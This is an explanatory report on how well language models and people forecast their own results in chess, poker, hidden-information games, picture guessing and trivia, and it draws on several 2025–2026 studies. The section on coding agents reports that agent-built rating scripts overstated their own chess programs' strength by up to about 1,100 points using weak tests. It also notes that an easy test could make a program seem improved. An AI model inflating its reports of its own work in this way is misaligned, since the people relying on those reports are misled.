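Suppose a player overrates itself by 200 points and meets an opponent of equal strength. It rates itself 200 points above the opponent, so it forecasts a score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%, but over many games it will score 50%. If there are no draws, its forecasts will have a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

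The same 200-point error does less damage when the players are badly mismatched:

| Opponent's true strength | Score the player expects | Score it gets | Excess in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points weaker | 97% | 91% | 6 |
| 200 points weaker | 91% | 76% | 15 |
| Equal | 76% | 50% | 26 |
| 200 points stronger | 50% | 24% | 26 |
| 400 points stronger | 24% | 9% | 15 |

A model could therefore look almost calibrated against very weak opponents while overrating itself by hundreds of rating points. An experimenter has to test it against opponents of roughly its own strength to find the error.

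An expected score also differs from the chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. If two equal players draw 40% of their games, each has an expected score of 50% but wins only 30% of the time.

### How well the models play

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) measured the playing strength of more than 50 models. Each model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that played random legal moves. On its turn, the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It saw no record of earlier moves. It lost if it was checkmated or repeatedly failed to give a valid instruction. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

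Most of the models rarely beat even this opponent. The 29 ordinary models in the main comparison won 0.7% of their games on average. The 15 reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, won 45.4%. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, won all 30 of its games.

The ordinary models lost about 72% of their games because they failed to follow the instructions, and only 3% because the random player checkmated them, since random moves rarely produce a checkmate. A model forecasting its chances would have to consider how often it will fail to follow the instructions as well as how good its moves are.

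GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Atari game, was one of the two best ordinary models in the study. Kolasani and colleagues tested the November 2024 version, which won one game against the random player, lost two and drew 27. Most of the draws must have come from the 100-move limit, since its games averaged 97 moves. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 48%, but it won only 3% of its games, so a forecast of a 48% chance of winning would have been 45 percentage points too high. The conditions differed from Caruso's, but a model with this record seems very unlikely to have been the strong player that ChatGPT claimed to be.

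The better models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Kolasani and colleagues gave each model the rating at which the Elo formula's expected total score matched its actual score. The best model they rated this way, o3 at its low setting, was rated 758 on a scale tied to the website chess.com, which they describe as slightly above the site's average. By the paper's formula, a rating based on 30 games against an equal opponent has a margin of error of about 124 points either way, so a claim 100 points too high might go undetected.

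Newer models play much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) estimated ratings of 2,071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2,201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared these with blitz (fast chess) ratings on another website, Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2,730. The two scales differ, so the models may not have improved by the full 1,300 points or more that separate their ratings from o3's.

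Mixing rating scales can lead to absurd forecasts. Joshi reports that a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a score of 1,367 in August 2026 on the text-chess leaderboard run by Kaggle, a data-science platform, but warns that this is not an Elo rating. Putting it into the Elo formula alongside the model's other rating, 2,201, would give the result that Gemini 3.1 Pro should score 99% against itself. A model's claimed rating can't be checked unless the claim includes which players the model is being compared with.

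None of these measurements included a forecast by the model. Because language models have improved at chess, ChatGPT's overrating of itself is not a good reason to assume that a chess-playing model of late 2026 does the same. A model that learned how well language models play chess from 2025 news might now underrate itself.

### Coding agents that rated their own programs

More systematic evidence on claimed ratings comes from models that wrote chess programs. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) examines 34 such programs. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote them between February and April 2026 in languages ranging from Java to Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The researchers avoided telling the agents how to program chess, and the agents largely decided for themselves how to test the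 results.

The researchers then measured the programs' strength independently. Each program that could take part played the same five reference opponents, with two minutes per side plus one second per move. Some lost every game or won every game, so the researchers also used games between the programs to estimate their strength.

Fifteen of the 34 programs came with an agent-designed rating script. Acher and Jézéquel write that four of these scripts gave ratings within 150 points of the outside rating and that the other eleven overestimated by 200 to 1,100. But in their tables, only two were within 150 points, while seven were 264 to 1,078 points too high and two were more than 200 points too low. The remaining four programs lack one of the two ratings. Two of the four programs that the text names as accurate had no such script.

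Most of the claimed ratings were still too high. The tables include 23 programs with both a claimed and an outside rating, counting those with and without a script. Four claims were within 150 points of the outside rating, and 15 were at least 200 points too high. The median claim was 283 points too high. A player who overestimated their rating by that much would expect to score 84% against an equally strong opponent, instead of 50%.

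The largest overestimate was for a chess program written in assembly language, which the agent rated at 2,481 and the researchers at 1,403. At the researchers' rating, the program would be expected to score about one point in 500 games against an opponent rated 2,481, instead of the 250 points implied by the agent's rating.

Much of the error came from the opponent the agents used to measure their programs' strength. Most agents tested their programs against Stockfish, a very strong free engine that can be limited to a chosen rating. On the researchers' hardware, Stockfish played at about 2,050 when set to 2,400, and at about 2,150 when set to 2,600. A program that matched Stockfish at the 2,400 setting would therefore seem about 350 points stronger than it was.

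The agents also ran very fast games, mostly at 50 to 200 milliseconds per move, which favours programs that search to a shallow, fixed depth. This may explain some of the gap, because a program's high rating could be accurate at a tenth of a second per move even if the program did badly in the researchers' longer games.

The agents typically played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, too few to estimate a rating precisely, and reported the result as a single number. Acher and Jézéquel put the standard error at about 300 Elo points. Their formula gives a much smaller error for an even match, about 110 points for 10 games and 63 for 30, but a larger one when one side wins nearly every game.

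Playing too few games should make ratings too low about as often as too high, unless agents tended to stop after a lucky result. To check how far the claims depended on a particular run, the researchers repeated the tests for 11 programs, playing 953 games. Nine of the 11 new ratings were within 150 points of the original claims, and the new ratings averaged 348 points above the outside ratings. Repeating the tests would have removed most of the effect of luck, so the main problem was the agents' method.

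Better methods produced more accurate estimates. One agent tested its program in 100 games against each of three Stockfish settings and rated it at 1,500. Games against the reference opponents put it at 1,499. The close match was partly luck, since the 1,499 rating had a margin of error of 171 points either way, and a second calculation that added games against the other programs gave 1,315.

The study can't show whether a model overestimates its own ability, because the agents rated their programs rather than themselves and based the ratings on games already played. An agent using the same fast games and mislabelled opponents might have overrated a stranger's program just as much, which researchers could test by having agents rate each other's work. The prompts may also have mattered, because the researchers could ask an agent to improve its program's rating, and an easy test would make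 the program seem improved. But the results do suggest that practice games alone would not make a model's forecasts accurate, and that the model would also need to know how good its practice opponents were.

### Human tournament players

Competitive chess players have much better information about their strength than the Atari models did, but they still overrate themselves slightly. For *Overconfidence in Tournaments* (2010), Park and Santos-Pinto asked players at two Californian poker tournaments and one Portuguese chess tournament what percentage of the field they would finish ahead of. The players were forecasting their rank, not their chance of winning, but each forecast could be compared with the player's actual result.

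| Tournament | Forecasts analysed | Average overestimate | Share of variation in results that forecasts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, March 2004 | 122 | 10.0 percentiles | 0.1% |
| Poker, May 2004 | 116 | 7.1 percentiles | 0.7% |
| Chess, July 2005 | 60 | 7.0 percentiles | 39% |

The chess players and the second group of poker players were too optimistic by almost the same amount, about seven percentiles, but the chess forecasts were far more useful. Corrected for that optimism, they would be a reasonable guide to the result, while the poker forecasts would still be close to random. Luck plays a larger part in poker, and the chess players could read everyone's Elo rating on a list at the entrance.

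Park and Santos-Pinto paid poker players for forecasting where they would finish, but only if the forecast was accurate to within about five percentiles. A player with no idea where they would finish had roughly the same chance of being within that margin whether they said 50 or 80, so the payments gave players little reason to be modest.

The researchers count players' bets as further evidence of overestimation, but this evidence has a similar weakness, because a taste for long odds would have led to the same choices. In the second poker tournament, players could take a guaranteed $2 or bet on finishing above some point in the field. The bet on finishing in the top tenth paid $20. A player with no idea of their rank would expect $2 from every option. Of 140 players, 48 chose the top-tenth bet and six of them won it. The average payout across all the options was $2.01.

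Stronger chess players made better forecasts of their tournament results. Among players with average tournament experience, the error was about three percentiles smaller for each extra 100 rating points, compared with an average error of 22 percentiles. Players estimated well how many entrants had lower ratings but didn't fully use this knowledge in their forecasts, since combining the two predicted the results better than the forecasts alone. The debating models similarly lowered their forecasts too little when they learned that they faced copies of themselves.

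The seven-percentile figure may be too high for chess players in general. About a third of the chess entrants didn't return the survey, and people who think they play well may be more likely to enter a tournament.

### A royal piece that can move in secret

In Regent Chess, the variant that Joshi studied, a player wins by capturing the opponent's secret royal piece. Each player's king begins as the royal piece. From their fourth turn, a player can secretly give royal status to any of their other pieces, and after 15 more moves they can do it again. The transfer doesn't use up the turn.

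With each move, the model listed squares where the royal piece might be, gave a probability for each, and assigned the remaining probability to all the other pieces combined. It played against a moderately strong program that followed fixed rules. The software recorded every secret transfer, so Joshi could later compare the model's probabilities with the royal piece's actual location.

In two batches of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, made 62 captures of pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. Only one capture was correct, out of 40 in the second batch and 22 in the first. A calibrated player would have been right at least 31 times.

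Over all its captures, the model's Brier score was 0.1445. A player that always spread its belief evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces would have scored 0.0203, about seven times better. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the opponent has 12 pieces left, an even guess gives each one an 8% chance of being royal and scores 0.007 when the captured piece isn't. A 90% prediction would score 0.81, more than a hundred times as much. The high-confidence captures accounted for about 99% of the difference between the model and the even guess in both batches.

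The royal piece may have been nearly impossible to find. Once secret transfers had become possible, no method that Joshi tested reliably beat the even guess, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. The opponent's choice of piece was fairly predictable, but the timing of its transfers was close to random. The model's failure to find the piece is therefore excusable, but it could have given low probabilities, and the even guess's results show how well that would have worked.

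Captures are also an unusual sample, because a piece that can be captured is often one the opponent has left exposed, and it is less likely than most to be royal. A good forecaster would allow for this, since it can see which pieces are exposed when it states its belief. But one hit in 62 does not measure the model's general accuracy. When Joshi scored its beliefs on every turn after the opening moves, they were still worse than the even guess, though by much less than at captures.

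Nor is Flash-Lite a typical model. Joshi cites a separate test of general calibration, ConfidenceBench, in which it came last of 15 models by a wide margin. Joshi's results for other models are better but come from very few captures:

| Model | Longest reply allowed, in tokens | Correct high-confidence captures | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 0.3% to 9% |
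| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 4% to 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 15% to 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 22% to 79% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.) A calibrated model would be right in at least half of these captures. The rates in the first three rows fall short by more than chance would easily explain, but the last two samples are too small to tell. Joshi advises against concluding that stronger models are better calibrated. Letting Gemini 3 Flash write longer replies raised its rate by 11 points, nearly as much as the 15-point gap between it and GPT-5 mini, a much weaker chess player.

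It is also unclear how much the stated beliefs influenced the moves. Flash-Lite made 91 captures after listing at least two squares where the royal piece might be, and 67 of them were on squares it hadn't listed. In one game, it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece happened to be royal, and the model won.

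Joshi asked for beliefs about a piece and never for the chance of winning, but in this game such beliefs sometimes imply a chance of winning. Capturing the royal piece wins immediately, so a player who captures a piece it is 90% sure is royal should put its chance of winning at 90% or more. Of Flash-Lite's 62 high-confidence captures, 61 did not win immediately. The model could still have won later, so scoring these implied forecasts would require the final results. It would also require asking the model for its chance of winning, because the model may not have inferred that chance from its beliefs about the piece.

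## Stated and true chances in poker and other hidden-information games

Poker hides information, as Regent Chess does, but a computer can calculate a hand's chance of winning from the other players' cards or from assumptions about them. Researchers can therefore check a stated chance one hand at a time. If a model puts its chance at 35% and the true figure is 20%, its estimate is 15 points too high, whether or not it wins the hand.

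### Equity and the price of a call

In Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. If at least two players stay in to the end, the one with the best five-card hand wins the pot.

A hand's *equity* is the share of the pot it would win on average if the remaining cards were dealt with no further betting. Programs usually estimate it by keeping the player's own cards and the visible shared cards fixed, dealing the rest at random many times, and recording who wins each time. *Approximating Poker Probabilities with Deep Learning* (2018) found that 1,000 deals estimated equity to within about two percentage points. The standard error for that many deals is about 1.6 points when the true equity is 50%, so the estimate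 will sometimes be off by more than two points.

A poker player's chance of winning depends partly on what the opponent might hold. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a paper in which language models write game-playing programs, includes a poker program that weights each possible opposing hand by its probability. The program adds the weighted wins to half the weighted ties, then divides by the total weight.

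Suppose a player holds two hearts, the board shows two more, and one shared card is still to come. The player wins with a flush if that card is a heart and loses otherwise. Nine of the 46 cards the player can't see are hearts, so the chance of winning is 9/46, or about 20%. The pot contains 150 chips, and calling costs 50.

The value of a call is the equity times the pot after the call, minus the cost of calling. Here calling costs 50 chips and would bring the pot to 200, so the call breaks even at an equity of 25%. With a true chance of 20%, it loses 10 chips on average (0.20 × 200 − 50). A player who believes the chance is 35% expects to gain 20 chips and calls. The player might have misremembered the figure rather than been optimistic, since 35% is the chance of completing the same flush with two cards to come.

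Some overestimates lose a player no money because they don't change the decision. If the true chance of winning had been 30%, a player who believed it was 45% would have called, and so would a player who knew the true chance. A model's winnings are therefore a poor measure of how accurate its beliefs are.

Equity also differs from the chance of winning the hand, because a player can win by making everyone else fold. Suppose a player with 30% equity bets, and the opponent folds 60% of the time. If the equity stays the same when the opponent calls, the player wins the pot 72% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). A model could correctly answer either 30% or 72% for the same hand, depending on whether it was asked for the equity or the chance of winning.

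### Equity claims in Poker Arena

In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) seated seven models at one table for 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Every model started each tournament with 1,000 chips. The researchers also scored the models on nine aspects of play, such as bluffing and bet sizing.

| Model | Tournaments won, out of 50 | Total change in chips | Rank on the average of the nine scores |
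|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | +15,730 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | −1,060 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 8 | +3,705 | 1 |
| Qwen3-max | 7 | −2,785 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5 | −937 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | −2,095 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 3 | −12,558 | 7 |

The models didn't forecast their chances of winning a tournament, but the results suggest what good forecasts would have been. With seven players, the average chance is 14%. Claude won 28% of the 50 tournaments and Kimi won 6%. With so few tournaments, Claude's true chance against this field could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 42%.

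The closest thing to a forecast in the study is what the models volunteered while they played. With each action, a model wrote two or three sentences of private reasoning. A program searched these for claims about equity and compared each claim with an equity computed from 1,000 random deals. The comparison forms part of one of the nine scores, *prediction accuracy*:

score = 0.40 × *H* + 0.40 × (1 − min(*E*/0.5, 1)) + 0.20 × *R*

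*H* is how often the model correctly named the type of hand it held, such as a pair or a flush. *E* is the average absolute difference between claimed and computed equity. An average error of 25 points earns half the marks for equity, and an error of 50 points or more earns none. *R* is the share of the model's texts with at least one expert term, such as "blocker" or "range" (the set of hands a player might hold).

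Adding the three parts together can hide the error in estimating equity, which is the part that matters here. For example, a model that names its hands correctly 90% of the time, misses the true equity by 20 points on average and uses expert terms in 90% of its texts scores 0.78. A model that names its hands equally well and has half the equity error, 10 points, scores only 0.70 if it uses expert terms in 10% of its texts.

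Singla and colleagues show these scores only in a chart with the other eight and don't separate the three parts, so a reader can't work out how far any model's equity estimates were from the true values.

Even a full table of *E* would not show whether the models were overconfident, because an absolute error drops the sign. A model that always overstates its chances by 15 points, one that always understates them by 15 and one that alternates between the two all have an average absolute error of 15 points. Their average signed errors would be +15, −15 and 0. The researchers must have had the signed differences to compute the absolute ones, so they could report the average signed error without playing another hand.

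The signed average would still need careful interpretation, because many of the claims were words that the program converted to percentages. It counted "monster" as 85%, "strong" as 70%, "marginal" as 50%, "weak" as 30%, and "nothing" or "air" as 15%. Because no word counts as more than 85% or less than 15%, a model that calls an unbeatable hand a "monster" is scored as 15 points too low, and one that calls a hand with a 2% chance "nothing" is scored as 13 points too high.

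The number of opponents also affects the chance of winning. A pair of aces, the best starting hand, beats one random hand about 85% of the time but beats six random hands only about 44% of the time. If a model at a full table calls its aces strong before the betting starts, any player would agree, yet the program would record an overestimate of 26 points. Reporting the numerical claims separately would avoid this problem.

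Two further details make the claims hard to score. Singla and colleagues don't specify which cards the simulation gave the opponents. If the cards were random, a model that correctly lowered its estimate after an opponent's large raise would look too pessimistic. Some claims are conditional. In one hand, Claude wrote that it would have about 40% equity if its opponent went all in with a pair of jacks or better, or with an ace and a king. That claim should be compared with Claude's equity against those hands alone.

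### Misread cards and wrong odds

A model that misreads its cards will usually state the wrong chance, and it may do so without any tendency to flatter itself. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, looked for such errors in models playing two-player hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a very strong program made by the company the researchers work for. ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal".)

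The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, misread about 2% of its hands. It mistook two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. The mistake usually began when the model first received the cards, and then persisted through the hand. All the models tested made this kind of error.

Mistakes this rare can't explain much miscalibration. Two cards of the same suit typically have two to four points more equity against a random hand than the same ranks in different suits, because they make flushes more often. An error of that size on 2% of hands would change the average stated equity by less than a tenth of a point. Some mistakes wouldn't affect equity at all, as when Claude Opus 4.5 described the king of hearts and nine of spades as suited after all five shared cards were out and no flush was possible.

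The paper's five examples of suit errors all make the hand look better than it was. This is weak evidence of optimism, because three quarters of all hands with two different ranks are unsuited. If the models misread suited and unsuited hands at the same rate, five errors picked at random would all make the hand look better about a quarter of the time.

Older models made larger errors. GPT-4 misread a board of a two, a six and three fives as five fives, so it wrongly predicted that the players would probably tie whatever cards they held.

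The match results also show why a researcher should judge forecasts against computed chances rather than wins and losses. Over 5,000 hands each, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 29 and 21 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). After a statistical correction for luck, these gains became losses of about 18 and 20 big blinds per 100 hands. If either model had forecast that it would come out ahead, it would have been right only because of luck.

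Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, checked the facts that models state in their reasoning, including hand strength and pot odds (the equity needed to break even on a call). They sampled 20 pieces of reasoning from each of five models and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, grade their factual accuracy from 0 to 2.

| Model | Leduc hold'em | Limit Texas hold'em |
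|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| o4-mini | 1.56 | 1.65 |

Leduc hold'em is a small game with six cards, and limit hold'em is Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Larger Qwen models made fewer mistakes. The grades aren't error rates, however, and GPT-4.1-mini graded its own reasoning as well as the other models', which may have helped it get the top mark in Leduc. Lin and colleagues checked the grader on 20 examples of professional-style reasoning, and it gave them all full marks. This shows that it can recognise good reasoning, but doesn't show whether it catches mistakes.

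In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o called a king and a ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, though an equity calculator gave the hand about 60%. By Poker Arena's word scale, that would be an underestimate of 30 points. The error may be smaller, because 60% is the hand's equity against a random hand, and it would be lower against an opponent who had shown strength by raising.

Training a model to reason like a professional did little to improve its factual accuracy. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 examples of expert play and then rewarded it for good moves. In Leduc, its grade for strategic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its factual grade rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. A version that could call a poker calculator, which returned the equity and a recommended move, received a factual grade of 1.92 in limit hold'em. A model with such a tool has little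 reason to guess its equity, although the calculated equity still depends on an assumption about the opponent's cards.

Poker Arena also scores factual accuracy, with results ranging from 0.60 for Kimi to 0.74 for Gemini. The score combines four kinds of accuracy, including whether the pot odds a model stated were within five points of the correct figure. The prompt gave the models the pot odds, so this part mainly tests copying. A model that never mentioned them got no marks for this part, so a low score may reflect omissions as well as mistakes.

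In the paper's main example of a misread hand, Kimi actually read its hand correctly. Kimi held the jack and queen of hearts, and the board showed the four, two and six of hearts and the nine of diamonds. Kimi wrote that it had a queen-high flush and bet. It did have five hearts, and it was right to think it was ahead of most hands. Singla and colleagues call this a hallucination because they say Kimi still needed a fifth heart and had only about 35% equity. They also fault Kimi for mentioning the ace and king of hearts, which were neither in its hand nor on the board, but Kimi had correctly named them as cards that could give an opponent a higher flush.

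### Beliefs and actions in five small games

Nobody knows exactly what a player should believe about an opponent's cards in full-size poker, but smaller games allow an exact answer. Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested three open models, Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, on five two-player games with hidden information. All three are small by 2026 standards, and none reasons at length before answering.

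The games included two forms of poker: Kuhn, which has three cards, and Leduc. In Goofspiel, the players bid cards at the same time. In Liar's Dice, they bid on the value of hidden dice, and in Dark Hex, they place stones on a board without seeing the opponent's. Each model played four computer opponents, ranging from a program that always bet to one that followed an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. The models made about 1.2 million decisions in the main runs.

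At every decision, the researchers asked the model for an action and, in a separate request, how likely it thought each possible hidden card, die or stone was. These estimates are beliefs about the hidden state, not forecasts of winning. The researchers compared them with the *equilibrium posterior*, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent follows the equilibrium strategy.

Kuhn poker shows how such a belief can imply a chance of winning. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip, receives one card and may bet one more chip, and the higher card wins. Suppose a player holds the queen and the opponent bets. An opponent playing an equilibrium strategy bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, so the player should give the king a probability of 75% and the jack 25%. The queen beats only the jack, so a player who calls has a 25% chance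 of winning. Calling costs one chip to win three, the same odds as in the flush example, so it breaks even on average.

Kingston and colleagues measured the gap between stated and correct beliefs by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each possibility. If the player with the queen states 50% for each card, both probabilities are off by 0.25, so the distance is 0.25. This is the amount of probability the player would have to move to reach the correct belief. The distance ranges from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs with no possibility in common.

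The distance doesn't show whether a player is too optimistic or too pessimistic. A player who was certain that the opponent held the king would also be 0.25 away from the correct belief, but would expect to lose every time. The player who said 50% would expect to win twice as often as they really would.

The models' average distances ranged from 0.250 to 0.288. Spreading the probability evenly would have given about 0.35. The researchers also computed the distance for a player who starts each hand with the correct belief and never changes it:

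| Model | Stated belief, all decisions | Unchanging belief, all decisions | Stated belief, later decisions | Unchanging belief, later decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.491 |
| OLMo | 0.283 | 0.180 | 0.423 | 0.419 |
| Mistral | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.428 | 0.417 |

Over all decisions, the unchanging belief was closer to the truth than any model. But it is correct by definition at a player's first decision in each hand, even when the opponent has already moved, whereas the models had to work out that belief themselves. "Later decisions" excludes those first decisions. On these later decisions, Qwen did somewhat better than the unchanging belief and the other two models did about as badly as it did, so the models seem to have learned little from their opponents' moves.

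The models also gave probability to cards the opponent couldn't have. Leduc has two cards of each rank, so when a player's card matches the shared card, the opponent can't hold that rank. The prompt explained this, but in 5% to 10% of their stated beliefs in Leduc, the models gave some probability to an impossible rank, nearly always in this situation. A player with such a pair is certain to win if neither player folds. Giving probability to a matching card in the opponent's hand implies that a tie is possible, so a win forecast derived from that belief would be too low.

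Kingston and colleagues then checked whether the models acted on their beliefs. For each decision, they worked out which actions would be best if the stated belief were correct, and how much probability the model put on those actions. Qwen put 53% on them, compared with 38% for a player choosing at random. The corresponding figures were 43% and 38% for Mistral, and 39% and 36% for OLMo.

Part of the reason is that some models' choices hardly depended on their cards. In the main runs, OLMo made the same choice in Kuhn poker whichever card it held, as long as the same actions were available, so any agreement between its choices and its beliefs was a coincidence. In the games where a model's actions mostly depended on what it saw, Qwen was 19 points above chance, Mistral was 17 points above, and OLMo was 4 points below. The figures for Mistral and OLMo each come from only four game-opponent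 pairings.

The fixed choices depended partly on how answers were sampled. In the main runs, the models always gave their most likely answer. When the researchers allowed a little randomness, OLMo's choices in Kuhn poker began to vary with its card, but the distances between stated and correct beliefs barely changed, ranging from 0.252 to 0.298.

The models' actions fitted their stated beliefs about as well as they fitted the equilibrium posterior. Qwen's actions, for instance, beat chance by 18 points when judged by its stated beliefs and by 19 points when judged by the equilibrium posterior. If the models had known more than they stated and played accordingly, their actions should have fitted the equilibrium posterior much better than the stated beliefs.

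The poor fit doesn't prove that the models ignored their beliefs. They were told to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit when asked for a belief, but were told nothing about the opponent when asked for an action. Suppose a model with the queen in Kuhn poker faces a bet. Asked for an action, it might guess that this opponent bets with any card, which makes a jack and a king equally likely. It would then call, expecting to gain one chip on average compared with folding. Asked for a belief about an unexploitable opponent, it might say that a king is 80% likely, in which case folding is better. Both answers make sense, and one of the four opponents did bet with any card, but the researchers would count the call as inconsistent with the stated belief.

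Models have also contradicted their stated confidence when betting outside games, so the different descriptions may not fully explain the mismatch. Kingston and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts. They could also test win forecasts directly by asking each model for its chance of winning the hand, since the games are small enough for a computer to calculate the exact answer.

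## Picture guessing, unfamiliar board games and simulated crises

A model can also forecast its own score in a game without an opponent, and a researcher can check the forecast by counting the score. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts with a version of Pictionary, a party game in which players guess what a quick drawing shows. The players predicted their scores rather than their chances of winning.

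### Guessing what a drawing shows

Each player saw 25 sketches by one of five amateur artists. The first five were for practice, and the players learned the right answers to those. They then predicted how many of the remaining 20 they would get right, guessed them without learning the answers, and estimated how many they had got right. The researchers tested 164 people and ran ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now very old models, 30 times each in May and June 2024.

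| Player | Predicted score, out of 20 | Actual score | Score estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Before the game, people and ChatGPT-4 both overestimated their scores by about 0.7 of a drawing. Afterward, people overestimated by 0.5 and ChatGPT-4 by 3.6. A calibrated player's estimates should not rise on average over 30 games, but ChatGPT-4's rose by 2.8 drawings.

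Gemini guessed few drawings correctly, and in 11 of its 30 runs it guessed none. If the practice drawings were as hard as the others, nearly four in five runs would have begun with five wrong guesses and five corrections. The model still predicted that it would get half of the drawings right, and afterwards it estimated that it had got more than half right.

Nobody marked the main round, so the models' only new evidence was the drawings and their own guesses. Cash and colleagues suggest that people remember how hard it felt to find an answer, and that models have no such experience. A list of 20 sensible-looking answers may also look like a good performance to a model. Asking a model to estimate the score of another player's list would help separate these explanations.

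ChatGPT-4 also rated its confidence in each guess, and these ratings separated right guesses from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people. ChatGPT-4 and people tended to be overconfident about the same words (correlation 0.91). Part of this overconfidence probably came from drawings that looked like something else to everyone, rather than from an inflated view of their own ability.

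People's estimates improved modestly after they played. Their average error, ignoring its direction, fell from 2.95 drawings to 2.36. But an earlier poster on the experiment, *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, reports that the fall in their average overestimate was small enough to be due to chance. Like the experienced college debaters, they became more precise without clearly becoming less optimistic.

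Before the game, ChatGPT-4's predictions of its score were off by an average of 1.47 drawings, half the error of people's predictions. This comparison favors the model because scores vary less across 30 runs of one program than across 164 people. Predicting the group's average score for every player would have given an average error of roughly 1.2 drawings for ChatGPT-4 and 1.8 for people, so both were less accurate than this simple method.

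A model that overestimates its own score can also overestimate its chance of winning, but not if it overestimates its opponent's score by the same amount. Suppose ChatGPT-4 played against a copy of itself, with scores varying as much as they did in the experiment. If it overestimated its own score by 0.7 and estimated the copy's correctly, it would forecast about a 63% chance of winning. If it overestimated its own score by 3.6, the forecast would be 95%. If it overestimated both scores equally, the forecast would be 50%, which is correct.

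### The same question after trivia games

Cash and colleagues repeated the before-and-after questions in two trivia games in early 2025, one with 22 questions and the other with 30. Each trivia question had two possible answers. Each model played each game 100 times, and 110 people played each game once. The table shows the average number of questions by which players overestimated their scores. Negative numbers are underestimates.

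| Player | First game, before | First game, after | Second game, before | Second game, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.4 | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +3.3 | +3.4 | +6.4 | +6.6 |
| Gemini Flash (1.5, then 2.0) | +4.9 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | −2.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +1.6 | +0.5 | +3.9 | +3.4 |

Gemini became more overconfident after playing each of the three games. ChatGPT became much more overconfident after the picture game but hardly more so after trivia. The two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, did not play the picture game. In the two games they played, Haiku became less overconfident, while Sonnet's estimates rose, which made them more accurate in the first game and less accurate in the second.

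*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a university article by Bittel, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. Haiku's results contradict this. People also adjusted in the wrong direction in the first trivia game, where their final estimate was 9.7 correct answers out of 22, fewer than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin.

### Judging board games that nobody has played

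A model might misjudge its chances of winning because it can't work out who is favoured in a game, even one in which it has no stake. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more basic ability in *Evaluating Language Models’ Evaluations of Games* by giving models the rules of 121 two-player board games, most of them newly invented variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, the players need four in a row on a ten-by-ten board, and the second player may place two pieces on the first turn. Each model estimated the likely outcome of each game 20 times, as an observer rather than a player.

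The researchers turned these answers into an *expected payoff* for the first player, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If the first player wins 60% of the time, draws 10% and loses 30%, the expected payoff is 0.3. Adding 1 to the payoff and halving the result gives the expected score used in chess, which is 65% here. An error of 0.2 in the payoff is therefore an error of 10 percentage points in the expected score.

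Collins and colleagues compared the models' estimates with those of about 20 people per game, who, like the models, hadn't played it. For 78 of the games, the researchers could also estimate the payoff if both sides played perfectly, which is always 1, 0 or −1.

| Source of the estimate | Within 0.5 of the perfect-play payoff | Average distance from it | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
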